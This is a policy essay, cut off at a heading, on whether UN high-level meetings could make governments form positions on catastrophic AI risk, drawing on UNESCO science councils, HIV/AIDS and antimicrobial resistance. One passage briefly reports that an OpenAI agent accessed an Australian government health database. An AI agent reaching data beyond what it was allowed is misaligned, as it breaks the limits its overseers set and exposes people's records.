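# Can UN high-level processes make states form positions on catastrophic AI risk?

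## What a UN high-level process is and what it could produce

The United Nations (UN) occasionally invites heads of state, heads of government or ministers to a high-level meeting on one subject, usually lasting a single day. The high-level process also includes the preparations, the text that delegations negotiate, the reports that the UN requests afterwards and the review meetings. Few subjects get a high-level meeting. Frank Tu Ngo, in *Can UN high-level meetings on health deliver real change?*, counted six health issues that the General Assembly, the UN body in which all 193 member states sit, had raised to this level since 1945.

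Campaigners now want the same for advanced AI. They worry about catastrophic AI risk, meaning very large-scale harm from misuse (for example in making biological weapons) or from loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA*, signed by 230 people in September 2024, requested a special session of the Assembly, outside its regular calendar, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle new problems at least as well as people can. In March 2026, the Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, with more than thirty signatories, repeated the request. It quoted an expert panel, convened by former presidents of the Assembly, which had called for "increasing the awareness of national and international leaders". The panel also wanted the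 session to discuss a global observatory, a certification system, a convention and an international agency, according to NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*.

Those making these requests hope that if the UN puts the subject in front of governments at the highest level, governments will have to learn about it, decide what they think and do something.

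Governments no longer ignore AI, but most do not appear to have a developed view of its catastrophic risks yet. At the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of thirteen African countries. All of them presented AI as a tool of development. Where they discussed risks, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and lost jobs, and they gave little attention to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Africa has 54 of the UN's members, and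 Iluobe and Selvan do not think it is unusual in putting adoption first.

Member states may soon have a multilateral framework for AI risks to negotiate. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to develop one within a year, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

### What the UN can oblige states to do

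The General Assembly gives each member one vote and may discuss almost anything. Its resolutions are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the UN budget. It can use them to commission reports, call meetings and create bodies, including the 40-member scientific panel on AI whose first findings the United Nations (2026) released in July. It can also adopt the text of a treaty, but a treaty binds only the states that then join it. A high-level meeting usually produces a political declaration, a negotiated text with no legal force.

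The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Every UN member state has agreed, under Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council can impose duties on governments that had no vote. It rarely uses this power to make general rules. Much of its work consists of briefings and statements, which are not binding. The country holding the monthly presidency can arrange a briefing fairly easily, as France did for frontier AI in September 2026.

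Under the Charter, the Secretary-General calls a special session when the Security Council or a majority of member states (97 governments) requests it. Both groups addressed their open letters to the President of the Assembly, who cannot grant a session alone, so one is harder to obtain than readers of the letters might think.

### How a meeting comes about

Somebody has to push for a high-level meeting for some years before it happens. Rodi, Obermeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Political rationale, aims, and outcomes of health-related high-level meetings and special sessions*, traced the 2011 meeting on non-communicable diseases, such as cancer and diabetes, back to September 2007, when the Caribbean Community, a group of fifteen countries and dependencies, began to gather like-minded states with the World Health Organization's support. The Community won support in the UN's Economic and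 Social Council and, in 2009, at a summit of Commonwealth leaders.

The sponsors then need a resolution in which the Assembly agrees to hold the meeting and sets the date, the level of attendance and the kind of text the meeting should produce. One paragraph can be enough. In 2016 diplomats in Geneva agreed on a draft health resolution that did not call for a meeting on tuberculosis. South Africa, which then chaired the Oslo Group of seven foreign ministries, prompted Namibia to propose one when the talks moved to New York. The final resolution included the paragraph, and the meeting took place in 2018. Rodi and colleagues thought this route had a drawback, because the sponsors had not built enough agreement beforehand.

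Negotiating the declaration takes weeks or months. The President of the Assembly usually appoints two ambassadors, who circulate a draft, collect amendments and seek a version that no delegation will oppose. In the last stage they often set a deadline after which silence counts as consent, so a single government can hold up the text by objecting. Ngo recounts that the United States blocked the adoption of a declaration at a September 2025 meeting on non-communicable diseases. The sponsors of a blocked text can still put it to a vote in the Assembly, but doing so shows that states disagree.

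Diplomats have normally finished the text before leaders arrive to read their short speeches. What happens afterwards depends on a few paragraphs near the end of the text. In them, the Assembly may ask governments for national plans, ask the Secretary-General for a progress report and schedule a review meeting. Campaigners care about these paragraphs. *Getting health back on the highest political agenda* (Akselrod, Cuevas Barron and colleagues, 2023) called for review summits in 2025, 2027 and 2029 almost six months before three health meetings planned for consecutive days in September 2023.

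### Three results, and how to recognise them

A high-level process could leave a country with three things: national expertise, a national position and follow-through. National expertise is people and offices, inside the state or on call to it, that can assess the threat without relying on other governments or companies. A national position is a view on a specific question that the government has stated officially and can be held to. Follow-through is the laws, budgets, staff or measured results that come after a stated commitment. Governments produce weak imitations of all three, so the tests for each need to be fairly strict.

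| Result | Evidence that counts | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| National expertise | A staffed office, or scientists under contract, with an assessment of their own to show | A contact person with other duties; a minister's attendance at a briefing |
| National position | An official answer to a question on which states could disagree, in a policy paper, a submission to the UN or an explained vote | A speech that calls the risk serious; silence while others adopt a text |
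| Follow-through | A law in force, money spent, posts filled, a measured change in the threat | A national action plan without money or staff; a second pledge |

Most of the confusion about what counts as a position comes from speeches. In the September 2026 debate, President Donald Trump said that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). That is a position because it answers a specific question, whether an international body should control AI, and other governments can hold Washington to it. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil called it an "unforgivable historical omission" not to address the regulation of AI and large technology companies. Brazil may well have detailed positions elsewhere, but that sentence doesn't show how it would vote on, say, licences for frontier developers.

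A state can give a speech about AI risk without having a position on it. Suppose the president of Toravia, an invented country with six million people and a UN mission of nine, tells the General Assembly that AI must serve humanity and that its dangers concern every nation. A speechwriter in the foreign ministry wrote that sentence in an afternoon. A month later, another delegation asks whether Toravia would support requiring AI developers to tell foreign governments when a system escapes their control. The mission asks the capital for instructions and gets none, because no ministry has considered the question.

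Two years later, the cabinet approves a four-page paper, and the mission submits it to the UN. Toravia now supports the 72-hour reporting duty for any system above a stated level of capability. This is a real position that a rival government could quote back to it. Yet no Toravian official is assigned to receive such reports, nobody could assess one, and parliament has passed nothing. To follow through, the government would first need to fill two posts and set up a telephone number for reports.

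### Five ways a meeting could cause them

The simplest way a UN high-level process can make states form positions is by setting a deadline. A delegation needs instructions to negotiate, so officials at home must draft a position, send it to the ministries of defence, justice and science, and get a senior official to clear it. Without a deadline, this work can wait for years. A deadline has less effect on a government that lets its regional group speak for it, as a small mission can do for an entire negotiation.

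The UN can also ask states for their views in writing. The General Assembly regularly requests that the Secretary-General collect member states' opinions on a subject, and each foreign ministry then receives a letter with questions and a deadline. The official who replies has to address those questions, whereas Toravia's speechwriter could choose something safe to say. Ministries face no penalty for not replying, so the states that do reply tend to be those that already cared about the subject.

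Requests for plans and reports come later and are meant to get governments to follow through. A government that owes the UN a progress report has to name an official to write it. That official then has a reason to want progress to report, but may also learn to exaggerate it.

A fourth route is capacity-building, which means giving states training, money or technical help so that they can take part and carry out the results. It is the only one of the five that gives a poor government resources it did not have before. At the summit in Barbados where Guterres spoke in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of the specialised chips on which AI runs, to give countries a basic level of computing power. Chips help a country build and use AI, but they do not by themselves provide people who can judge whether a frontier system is dangerous. That expertise is closer to what President Emmanuel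 Macron of France had in mind in September when he called for "the capacity to audit these models".

Finally, governments watch one another. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how a norm, a shared standard of proper conduct, spreads between states. Committed advocates first persuade a few governments. Once enough have adopted the norm, others follow even without pressure from their own citizens, because they want to count as respectable members of international society. A high-level meeting should speed this up by letting governments see what the others are doing. They also see refusals, and if a powerful state flatly rejects a proposal, hesitant governments know they would not be alone in refusing.

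### UNESCO and the science offices

The best evidence that a UN body can lead governments to create offices they had not sought comes from research on science policy. In *International organizations as teachers of norms*, Martha Finnemore (1993) asked why states across the world had set up national bureaucracies to direct science policy. She found no correlation between the pattern of adoption and indicators of need, such as a country's number of scientists, its research spending or the presence of a military rival. The Congo created its national council for scientific research in 1963, when it reported nine scientists in research and development jobs. Cameroon created one in 1965, when it reported eighty.

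The work of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, did explain the pattern. UNESCO surveyed existing research councils, held regional conferences, published model structures and sent missions to fifteen countries, including Algeria and Zambia, to establish science-policy bodies. The records on Lebanon show how closely its staff were involved. In 1961 the UNESCO official Yvan de Hemptinne proposed a coordinating body for Lebanese science, and a Lebanese commission drafted a law that November. By February 1962 UNESCO had commented on the commission's draft and written a new version that combined it with de Hemptinne's. He had wanted to guarantee the council at least one percent of the state budget. UNESCO's consultants were still writing reports on the organisation of Lebanese science in 1968.

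UNESCO's work on science councils gives some support to the hope that a UN process could lead states to form positions on AI risk. It suggests that a government can set up an office without first feeling threatened, if someone gives it a reason and a design. But UNESCO's influence came from years of staff work, which was much closer to capacity-building than to a day of speeches. Science councils also had few opponents. Setting one up does not mean taking sides against the United States or the companies a government depends on for technology, as a position on AI risk might.

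### Form without substance

A council with only nine scientists to coordinate may exist mainly for show. Finnemore's *Norms, culture, and world politics* reviews work by sociologists, including John Meyer and Francisco Ramirez, who expected states to resemble one another far more on paper than in practice. In their account, governments adopt ministries, plans and constitutions because a modern state is supposed to have them. Adopting them is easy and earns approval abroad, while daily work goes on much as before. Sociologists call this gap between form and practice decoupling. If they are right, a UN process on AI would lead countries with very different needs to adopt similar strategies within a few years of each other, and most of those strategies would have no budget.

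Research on other bodies suggests the same. Tallberg, Lundgren and colleagues (2018) studied how international organisations take up new norms and found that shallow adoption was more common than deep adoption and required less demanding conditions. The parallel is loose because they studied organisations, not states. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer one. It examined AI policy in nineteen countries and the European Union, none of them home to a frontier developer. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas, such as testing and incident reporting, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings.

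Finnemore and the sociologists agree that outside influence leads states to set up offices and adopt plans, but they disagree about how much this matters. Counting offices or plans can't settle the question. That takes evidence of staff, spending and a decision that the office changed. Even an office with none of these may be useful to a later government that has a reason to act.

### Did the meeting do it?

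If a state holds no view one year, attends a high-level meeting the next, and has an office, a position and a law the year after, the meeting may have caused all three. Alternatively, growing alarm about the threat may have led to the meeting and would have led the state to act without it. Rodi and colleagues compared meetings on five health subjects and conceded that the results might only reflect favourable conditions that already existed. They also noticed that national progress often began before the meeting, while momentum was building.

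*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues for a rival cause, that how bad states think losing control of AI would be drives their policy. It cites the expert warnings of 2023, the declaration on frontier AI that 28 countries signed that year at Bletchley Park in England, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. None of this required the UN. But the Bletchley declaration came out of a summit, so the same sequence could also be cited as evidence that summits influence state policy.

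UN meetings can also coincide with other events that prompt states to act. On 23 September 2026, the day the Security Council held its briefing on frontier AI, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent, an AI system acting on its own, had accessed a government health statistics database. If Australia passes an AI law in 2027, its ministers will have had at least two reasons to do so, and the database access is the more likely cause.

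Some evidence distinguishes between possible causes better than the order of events does. A state that acts with little need of its own is stronger evidence of UN influence than one that has just suffered an incident, which is why the Congo's nine scientists matter to Finnemore's argument. Other useful evidence would be that states that received a request or a mission acted while similar states that received neither did not. National laws that repeat the UN's recommendations also help, as do documents in which officials give their reasons. Finnemore found that virtually all the founding texts that countries had drafted themselves cited a UNESCO conference as the prompt, and that most followed its recommendations. However, she read them at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris and acknowledged that an international organisation's archive may favour the conclusion that the organisation acted first,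 so national archives would have been a better source.

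## HIV/AIDS at the Security Council and the General Assembly, 2000–2001

People who hope that UN meetings change what governments do can cite HIV/AIDS as an example. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, but the Security Council did not discuss it until January 2000, and the General Assembly held its special session on it in June 2001. By early 2000, some 33.6 million people had HIV, 23.3 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Time's *Addressing Africa's Agony*. Of the five health subjects that Rodi and colleagues compared, HIV was the only one on which a UN meeting was followed by both a very large rise in spending and a steep fall in deaths.

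### A disease on the Security Council's agenda

The United States held the Council's presidency in January 2000. Its ambassador, Richard Holbrooke, devoted the first session of the year to AIDS in Africa, with Vice President Al Gore in the chair. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Debate on Impact of AIDS on Peace and Security* (2000), the meeting lasted more than seven hours and was the first at which the Council discussed a health issue as a threat to peace. Secretary-General Kofi Annan told members that AIDS had killed about ten times as many people in Africa the year before as armed conflict had. Gore said the administration had asked Congress to raise its spending on AIDS in poorer countries from $100 million to $325 million. Peter Piot, who ran the joint UN programme on the disease, UNAIDS, pointed out that the world had found hundreds of billions of dollars to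 deal with the Y2K computer bug, compared with $150 million for AIDS prevention in the worst-affected countries in 1997.

Time reported that China and Russia refused to join in because they thought the Council was the wrong forum. Namibia's health minister, Libertine Amathila, also said that HIV was outside the Council's purview. She thought the Council could help most by ending Africa's wars, which would free money for social problems.

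In July the Council, including China and Russia, unanimously adopted Resolution 1308, which the United States had sponsored. *Security Council resolution 1308 (2000)* (UN Security Council, 2000) is much narrower than the January speeches and deals mostly with peacekeepers. The Council could have used its binding powers, but it only encouraged "interested" states to consider offering testing and treatment to the troops they send on missions. Its one firm request was to the Secretary-General, for more training of peacekeepers. According to the United Nations (2000), the British ambassador said at the same meeting that the Council did not have the main responsibility for AIDS, and the Ukrainian ambassador proposed a special session of the General Assembly.

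Some governments had acted without waiting for either body. Canada told the Council in July that it would spend $120 million on AIDS over three years, compared with $22 million in 1999.

### The argument over who to name

Rodi and colleagues attributed the special session to campaigning by UNAIDS, Annan's personal commitment, the Security Council's attention, and activists who had been fighting for people with HIV since the 1980s. In 1998, UNAIDS had published its first comprehensive data on the epidemic, which *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* describes as an "information arsenal" for people seeking more money.

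The negotiators disagreed about the debts of poor countries, a proposed global AIDS fund and the limits on participation by non-governmental organisations (Center for Reproductive Rights, 2001). They fought hardest over the draft's list of groups at particularly high risk, which included men who have sex with men, sex workers and people who inject drugs. Canada, Australia and several Latin American and European countries had accepted this wording, while the United States, Egypt, Libya and the Vatican tried to delete it, according to Human Rights Watch (2001). In the *Guardian*, Boseley (2001) described Egypt, the Gulf states, Pakistan and Malaysia as the most vocal opponents. The opponents got the list removed. aidsmap's *UN Declaration of Commitment on HIV/AIDS* notes that the negotiators also cut a reference to UNAIDS's guidelines on human rights.

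This part of the process most clearly produced national positions. To negotiate this paragraph, a government had to decide whether it would promise in writing to help gay men, while calling AIDS a tragedy required no decision. Some of these positions were still held in 2021, when the Assembly had to vote on another HIV declaration. It passed by 162 votes to 4, with Russia, Belarus, Nicaragua and Syria against. Health Policy Watch reported that Egypt and Libya voted in favour but disassociated themselves from the references to "key populations", the UN's current term for roughly the same groups. A high-level process can lead governments to form positions that its organisers do not want.

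### How the declaration made work for ministries

All 189 member states adopted the UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Commitment on HIV/AIDS* on 27 June 2001, accepting targets with deadlines. By 2003, each government was to have a strategy involving ministries other than health, and to include HIV in its development plans and budget. The share of people aged 15 to 24 with HIV was to fall by a quarter in the most affected countries by 2005, and worldwide by 2010.

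In his 2000 report to the Millennium Assembly, Annan had already called for the 25 percent cut, and diplomats had quoted the goal in the Security Council that July. The special session added an earlier deadline for the domestic steps. A government could meet that deadline by holding meetings and writing documents, well before anybody could tell whether infections had fallen.

UNAIDS then turned the promises into a standard set of indicators covering government spending, policies, the share of people receiving services, and new infections among young people and babies. For the policy indicators, it sent every government twenty questions to answer with yes, no or not applicable, including whether the country had studied the effect of HIV on its economy and society and whether it had an HIV strategy for its armed forces and police. The Secretary-General requested a national report from all 189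 states, and 103 replied in time for UNAIDS's *Progress Report on the Global Response to the HIV/AIDS Epidemic, 2003* (2003). The national AIDS committee or a similar body oversaw most of these reports, and at least three ministries contributed to more than three quarters of them.

Annan presented the results to the Assembly in what a United Nations release called a "report card". Most of the states that had stayed out joined in later rounds.

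| Round | Countries reporting | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 103 of 189 | 54% | UNAIDS |
| 2006 | 115 of 189 | 61% | UNAIDS |
| 2008 (to 7 March) | 147 of 192 | 77% | UNAIDS |
| 2013 | 171 of 193 | 89% | Knoema |
| 2014 | 180 of 193 | 93% | Knoema |

The figures for 2013 and 2014 come from Knoema, a data aggregator, and the others from UNAIDS. *Much progress to report* (UNAIDS, 2008) describes how the agency helped governments take part. It ran regional workshops for the officials who compile the data and sent 25 consultants to countries that needed help. It also published each report exactly as the government had submitted it, so that anyone could compare neighbouring countries. Civil servants in Dushanbe, Tajikistan, finished their report on the night of the January 2008 deadline in a building without heating. Rich countries took less trouble, and by March only 53 percent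 of countries in western and central Europe had reported, compared with 94 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and all of those in the Caribbean.

### What the reports contained

By June 2003, 87 governments had fully answered the twenty questions. Of these, 93 percent said they had a national strategy, and 88 percent said they had a working national body that coordinated ministries on HIV. UNAIDS's separate count put the share of countries with national strategies and planning mechanisms at 78 percent in 2002 and 93 percent in 2003, according to the United Nations' *Progress towards implementation of the Declaration of Commitment on HIV/AIDS* (2003). Both years fall after the special session, so the rise is little help in estimating how many countries had a plan before the session. Some did, since UNAIDS told the Security Council in July 2000 that Tanzania had finished setting up a national coordinating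 body and that Malawi was raising money for an existing strategy.

According to the Secretary-General's report, few governments had implemented these strategies effectively, mainly because they lacked money, skills and staff. Only 40 percent of the countries that reported gave any data on services, behaviour or infections, which are much harder to produce than yes-or-no answers. There are also signs that governments overstated their progress. In 2003, 92 percent of those with general development plans said they had integrated HIV into them. But 44 percent of the national AIDS commissions that UNAIDS surveyed in Africa in spring 2004 had no formal link to their country's planning against poverty. The two surveys asked somewhat different questions, but a commission without such a link is unlikely to have much influence on the plan.

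In a more independent assessment, UNAIDS and USAID asked national experts in 44 countries to rate their own country's AIDS programme. The experts reported clear gains over the previous two years in organisation, political support and resources, but little improvement on human rights.

National expertise grew too, often with outside help. Of 28 responding countries in which more than one percent of adults had HIV, 16 had studied the epidemic's social and economic effects. Malawi did so with technical assistance from the UN Development Programme and the World Bank. Botswana went further than most in 2002 by appointing full-time HIV officers in its police, army and prison service, which counts for more than writing a strategy.

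### The money

After the special session, aid for HIV rose from nearly $1.6 billion in 2001 to nearly $12 billion in 2011, totalling about $74.8 billion over the period, according to Rodi and colleagues. Some governments also committed more of their own money. China's central government raised its budget for HIV prevention from about $1.8 million in 2001 to $12 million in 2002, UNAIDS reported, and Lesotho and Malawi promised two percent of their national budgets.

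Much of the aid passed through two new channels. One was the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which donors pay into and countries apply to with proposals. The Assembly had endorsed the idea in its declaration, and the Fund began work in 2002. By July 2003 it had pledges of almost $4.6 billion and had approved proposals worth $1.5 billion in 93 countries. To apply, a country needed a committee of officials, charities and other groups. About a quarter of the governments that answered UNAIDS's questions used this committee as their coordinating body for HIV in general, so the prospect of a grant explains some of the institutions that might otherwise be credited to the declaration.

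The other channel was the US President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which President George W. Bush announced in 2003. Congress approves its budget, and US officials decide how to spend it. The United States pledged nearly $76 billion through PEPFAR between 2003 and 2019, while the Global Fund provided nearly $24.5 billion for HIV between 2002 and 2020. The two sums overlap because the United States is the Fund's largest donor.

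The money mainly changed treatment. In 2003, more than four million people in sub-Saharan Africa needed antiretroviral drugs, which stop the virus from multiplying, and about 50,000 were getting them. UNAIDS estimated in July 2025 that AIDS deaths worldwide peaked at about 2.1 million in 2004 and had fallen to about 630,000 by 2024. New infections fell from about 3.4 million a year in the mid-1990s to 1.3 million. Even so, no country reached the targets set in 2001, as Rodi and colleagues acknowledged.

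### What would have happened anyway

The special session cannot have started the worldwide decline in new infections, which was already under way when the Assembly met. It is more likely to have contributed to the fall in deaths, which began three years later, but treatment had also become far cheaper. Effective drug combinations cost about $12,000 per patient per year when they appeared in 1996, according to *Rethinking the conceptual terrain of AIDS scholarship*. Activists made access to them the main subject of the international AIDS conference in Durban in July 2000. In February 2001, four months before the special session, the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic combination for $350 a year. At the old price, the $12 billion of 2011 would have treated only a million people, even if all of it had gone to treatment.

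Governments and donors were also doing more about AIDS. UNAIDS described a "quantum leap" in national and international responses between May 1999 and April 2001, two months before the session. UNAIDS was reporting on its own success, but Canada's budget and Gore's request to Congress support its claim. Aid in general was also growing, from $53.6 billion in 2000 to $61.1 billion in 2003. Bush might well have created PEPFAR without any UN declaration, because he had domestic political reasons to do so, including pressure from evangelical Christians and from officials who feared what the epidemic would do to African states.

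Finnemore's test for the science offices was whether states with little need acted too. Applied to HIV, it gives mixed results. Every responding government in sub-Saharan Africa, in Asia and the Pacific, and in eastern Europe and central Asia said it had a national strategy, although some of those countries had very few infections, which suggests UN influence. But high-income countries were less likely to have a strategy, and several states with little HIV told UNAIDS that they saw no pressing need to include HIV in their development plans. Spending followed the epidemic and national wealth more closely than the declaration. Tajikistan's government, for example, spent $132,000 on HIV in 2002.

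The special session probably did little to lower the price of drugs or to persuade Congress. But if the Assembly had not asked them to, 180 governments would probably not have answered the same questions about HIV publicly and at regular intervals. The session also secured every member state's backing for the planned global fund and gave ministries a deadline for finishing a strategy. These results were useful, but they mostly helped governments spend money that came from other sources.

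### Soldiers and collapsing states

Holbrooke and Gore had brought AIDS to the Security Council by presenting it as a danger to peace. Two claims supported this argument. UNAIDS had said in 1998 that soldiers were two to five times as likely as civilians to have sexually transmitted infections, including HIV, and that the gap widened in wartime. The US National Intelligence Council, which writes the government's long-range assessments, warned in 2000 that the epidemic could make armies unmanageable and bring down whole societies in southern and parts of eastern Africa. In 2002 it added China, India, Russia, Ethiopia and Nigeria as a "second wave" of countries at risk.

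Researchers later challenged most of these claims. In *AIDS, security and the military in Africa*, Whiteside, de Waal and Gebre-Tensae (2006) found that soldiers did not necessarily have higher HIV rates than civilians and that armies were generally well placed to withstand the disease. They called the evidence that war spreads the virus "meagre" and the threat to international security "speculative".

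Three years later a larger project, which had commissioned 29 studies, reached similar conclusions. Its report, *HIV/AIDS, Security and Conflict* by de Waal, Klot and colleagues, explains that infantry recruits are mostly young men from poor rural areas, where HIV is often less common than in the cities, though longer-serving soldiers may have higher rates than civilians of their age. Armies also expect to lose people and usually have several qualified candidates for each vacancy, although a poor country's army will struggle to replace its few specialists. The second wave never arrived on anything like the southern African scale. Some uncertainty remains, because armies keep their infection rates secret and because the huge international response may have helped to prevent the worst.

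The weak evidence does not appear to have hurt the effort, and for some years it helped. De Waal and colleagues rejected the predictions but thought these predictions had strongly influenced the coalition behind PEPFAR and had led many armed forces to act faster. Aid kept growing for at least five years after the 2006 article. *Dimensions of Health Security* records that the Council adopted another resolution on HIV, number 1983, in 2011.

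However, thinking of HIV as a short emergency left governments less prepared for an epidemic whose effects unfold over generations. The focus on armies and peacekeepers left out the police and soldiers demobilized after a war. The Council had encouraged voluntary testing, yet ten of the fifteen largest contributors of UN peacekeepers had compulsory testing policies when the project reported.

The AIDS campaign could survive the failure of the security argument because people could already see that AIDS was killing millions. A failed prediction could do more damage to a campaign on catastrophic AI risk, because the catastrophe itself is still a forecast.

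### When the donor stops paying

On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a 90-day halt to American development aid. Within two weeks the State Department had exempted HIV treatment, but most prevention work stayed frozen, and clinics that relied on American money closed or dismissed staff. In July UNAIDS estimated that a permanent end to US support for HIV programmes would cause about four million more deaths and six million more infections by 2029.

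How badly a country suffered depended largely on how much of its HIV response it had been paying for itself. South Africa buys most of its own antiretroviral drugs, and PEPFAR had supplied about 17 percent of its HIV budget. It could keep treating patients, but it still lost thousands of health workers whose salaries the United States had paid. Countries that had also relied on the United States for drugs lacked that protection. All of them had national strategies and had reported to the UN for years, but these documents did not oblige any donor to continue. Some of the apparent follow-through by governments had been paid for by the US Congress.

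Since late 2025 the United States has been signing agreements with African governments, beginning with Kenya, under which those governments are to take over more of the cost. The reporting system is also at risk because it depends on UNAIDS, which depends on voluntary contributions. In September 2025 Secretary-General Guterres proposed closing the agency by the end of 2026 and moving its work elsewhere in the UN.

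## Antimicrobial resistance at the General Assembly, 2016 and 2024

Some microbes survive the drugs that used to kill them, and the survivors multiply. Hospitals, pharmacies and farms speed this up when they use antibiotics carelessly. In 2021 about 1.14 million people died because drugs failed against resistant bacteria, and such bacteria played some part in 4.71 million deaths. Both estimates appear in *Implementing the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a joint report by the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's food and environment agencies (FAO and UNEP) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH). The report also cites a forecast that resistance will kill 39 million people between 2025 and 2050.

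Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) resembles catastrophic AI risk in that experts warned of very large future harm before most ministries had staff working on it. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, said in his 1945 Nobel lecture that it was easy to make microbes resistant to the drug. In 2016 AMR was killing an estimated 700,000 people a year, and forecasters expected 9.5 million deaths a year by 2050. Yet in 2017 only 79 countries had a national action plan, which requires far fewer resources than a staffed office. Unlike an AI catastrophe, AMR was already causing deaths that doctors could count.

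### A campaign without surprises

Britain and Sweden wanted a high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance, and they tried to make sure every delegation had heard of the idea before negotiations began. They recruited like-minded governments in every WHO region, raised the subject at G7 and G20 meetings, and kept in touch with WHO's departments. Rodi and colleagues found that by the time the Oslo Group introduced a resolution to hold the meeting, all sides knew what the sponsors wanted and what worried the others.

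In the declaration from the Assembly's September 2016 meeting, governments promised to write national action plans and to deal with resistance in people, animals and the environment together, an approach known as One Health. They endorsed an existing global action plan and agreed to set up a group of international agencies to coordinate the work. But Rodi and colleagues compared five declarations, and this was the only one without a measurable target with a deadline. Nobody scheduled a review meeting either.

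The sponsors may have got such wide agreement partly because they asked for so little. A health minister could accept the text without deciding anything that the country's farmers, doctors or drug companies would oppose. The HIV negotiators had fought over whom to name, which forced many of them to take a position.

### Many plans, few budgets

WHO and its partners have sent governments an annual questionnaire about resistance since 2017. Officials grade their own country, choosing a level from A to E on most questions. The figures below come from this survey, as reported by the four organisations, except for two rows. The 2020 figure is from Rodi and colleagues. The 2023 figures, apart from the share with a plan, are from *Unlocking AMR Financing* (2025), a brief by ReAct, a network that campaigns on antibiotic resistance.

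| Year | Had a plan | Were carrying it out | Had costed, budgeted and monitored it | Had set money aside in the national budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 79 of 194 (41%) | – | – | – |
| 2020 | – | 27 of 136 (20%) | – | – |
| 2021 | – | – | 31 of 163 (19%) | – |
| 2022 | 77% of 194 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 85% of 194 | 67% of 177 | 29% of 177 | 11% of 177 |
| 2024 | 170 of 194 (88%) | 124 of 186 (67%) | 54 of 186 (29%) | 18 of 186 (10%) |

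For 2023, *Conference report of the 2024 Antimicrobial Resistance Meeting* puts the share of budgeted and monitored plans at 25 percent, not 29.

The share of countries carrying out their plans is unlikely to have more than tripled between 2020 and 2023, although the third column gives that impression. Rodi and colleagues probably counted only countries with a costed, budgeted and monitored plan, because the 20 percent in 2020 is almost identical to the 19 percent that met this stricter standard in 2021. On that standard, the share rose from about a fifth to less than a third in four years.

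Some of the reported increase in plans also reflects a higher response rate. The share of countries that did not answer fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 4 percent in 2024, but about 90 percent of those that did answer had a plan in each year. Most of the real growth therefore came before 2022.

In 2024, 96 percent of the low-income countries that responded had a plan, compared with 87 percent of the high-income countries. Low-income countries were the most likely to have a costed, budgeted and monitored plan (42 percent), and upper-middle-income countries were the least likely (12 percent). But none of the 73 low-income and lower-middle-income countries that responded had set money aside for the plan in its national budget. Eighteen countries had done so, and 16 of them were high-income.

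This looks like the pattern Finnemore found with science councils, because the governments with the least money to spend on a plan were the most ready to adopt one. International organisations gave them a reason to write plans and helped them do it. WHO provides a costing tool, and governments that hope for aid have good reason to work out what their plans would cost. Upper-middle-income countries receive less aid, so they have less reason to do this.

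The figures on national budgets probably overstate the neglect. Of the 62 high-income countries that responded, 46 had no budget line for resistance, but a government can pay for hospital hygiene or veterinary inspections without one. The four organisations assumed that many countries were using other funds, and they recommended including the work in ordinary health and farming budgets.

### How good are the plans?

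The four organisations acknowledge an obvious weakness in the survey, which is that officials may flatter their own country. In autumn 2024 a European project asked officials in 30 countries more detailed questions. *Strengthening antimicrobial resistance governance in Europe* reports that only eight of the 28 countries that replied said they had a comprehensive plan for people, animals and the environment sufficiently in place. Most of the others said their plans did not yet represent all three sectors properly. The countries surveyed were mostly rich and had experienced health ministries. The project also relied on officials' own answers, but officials evidently answered less favourably when asked about the quality of a plan than when asked whether one existed.

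The gap between writing a plan and funding it is even clearer in Africa. According to *The WHO costing and budgeting tool for national action plans*, all 47 countries in WHO's African region had written a plan by 2025, and 35 had reported in the 2024 survey that their government had approved it and was carrying it out. But *Perspectives on the Regional Strategy for Implementation of National Action Plans*, which draws on answers from the officials responsible for antimicrobial resistance, reports that 26 countries had no dedicated budget line for it. Guinea's official asked for one. In December 2026 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention said that only a third of the continent's plans were costed, budgeted and monitored.

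The four organisations, which had helped governments write many of these plans, also criticised many of them for being too ambitious, having unclear priorities and lacking money and monitoring. They found that 125 of 145 published plans did not mention social factors such as sex, which affect who catches resistant infections and who gets treatment.

Even a government that pays for its plan may not reduce resistance much. Britain, one of the two sponsors of the 2016 meeting, has written three five-year plans, and it spent more than £560 million on its programme between 2020–21 and 2023–24. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025) reports progress in cutting antibiotic use in animals but very little in reducing resistant infections in people. It also notes that the latest plan's targets were less ambitious than the previous plan's. Britain has followed through better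 than most countries, but resistance still contributes to about 35,200 deaths there each year.

### The request that came first

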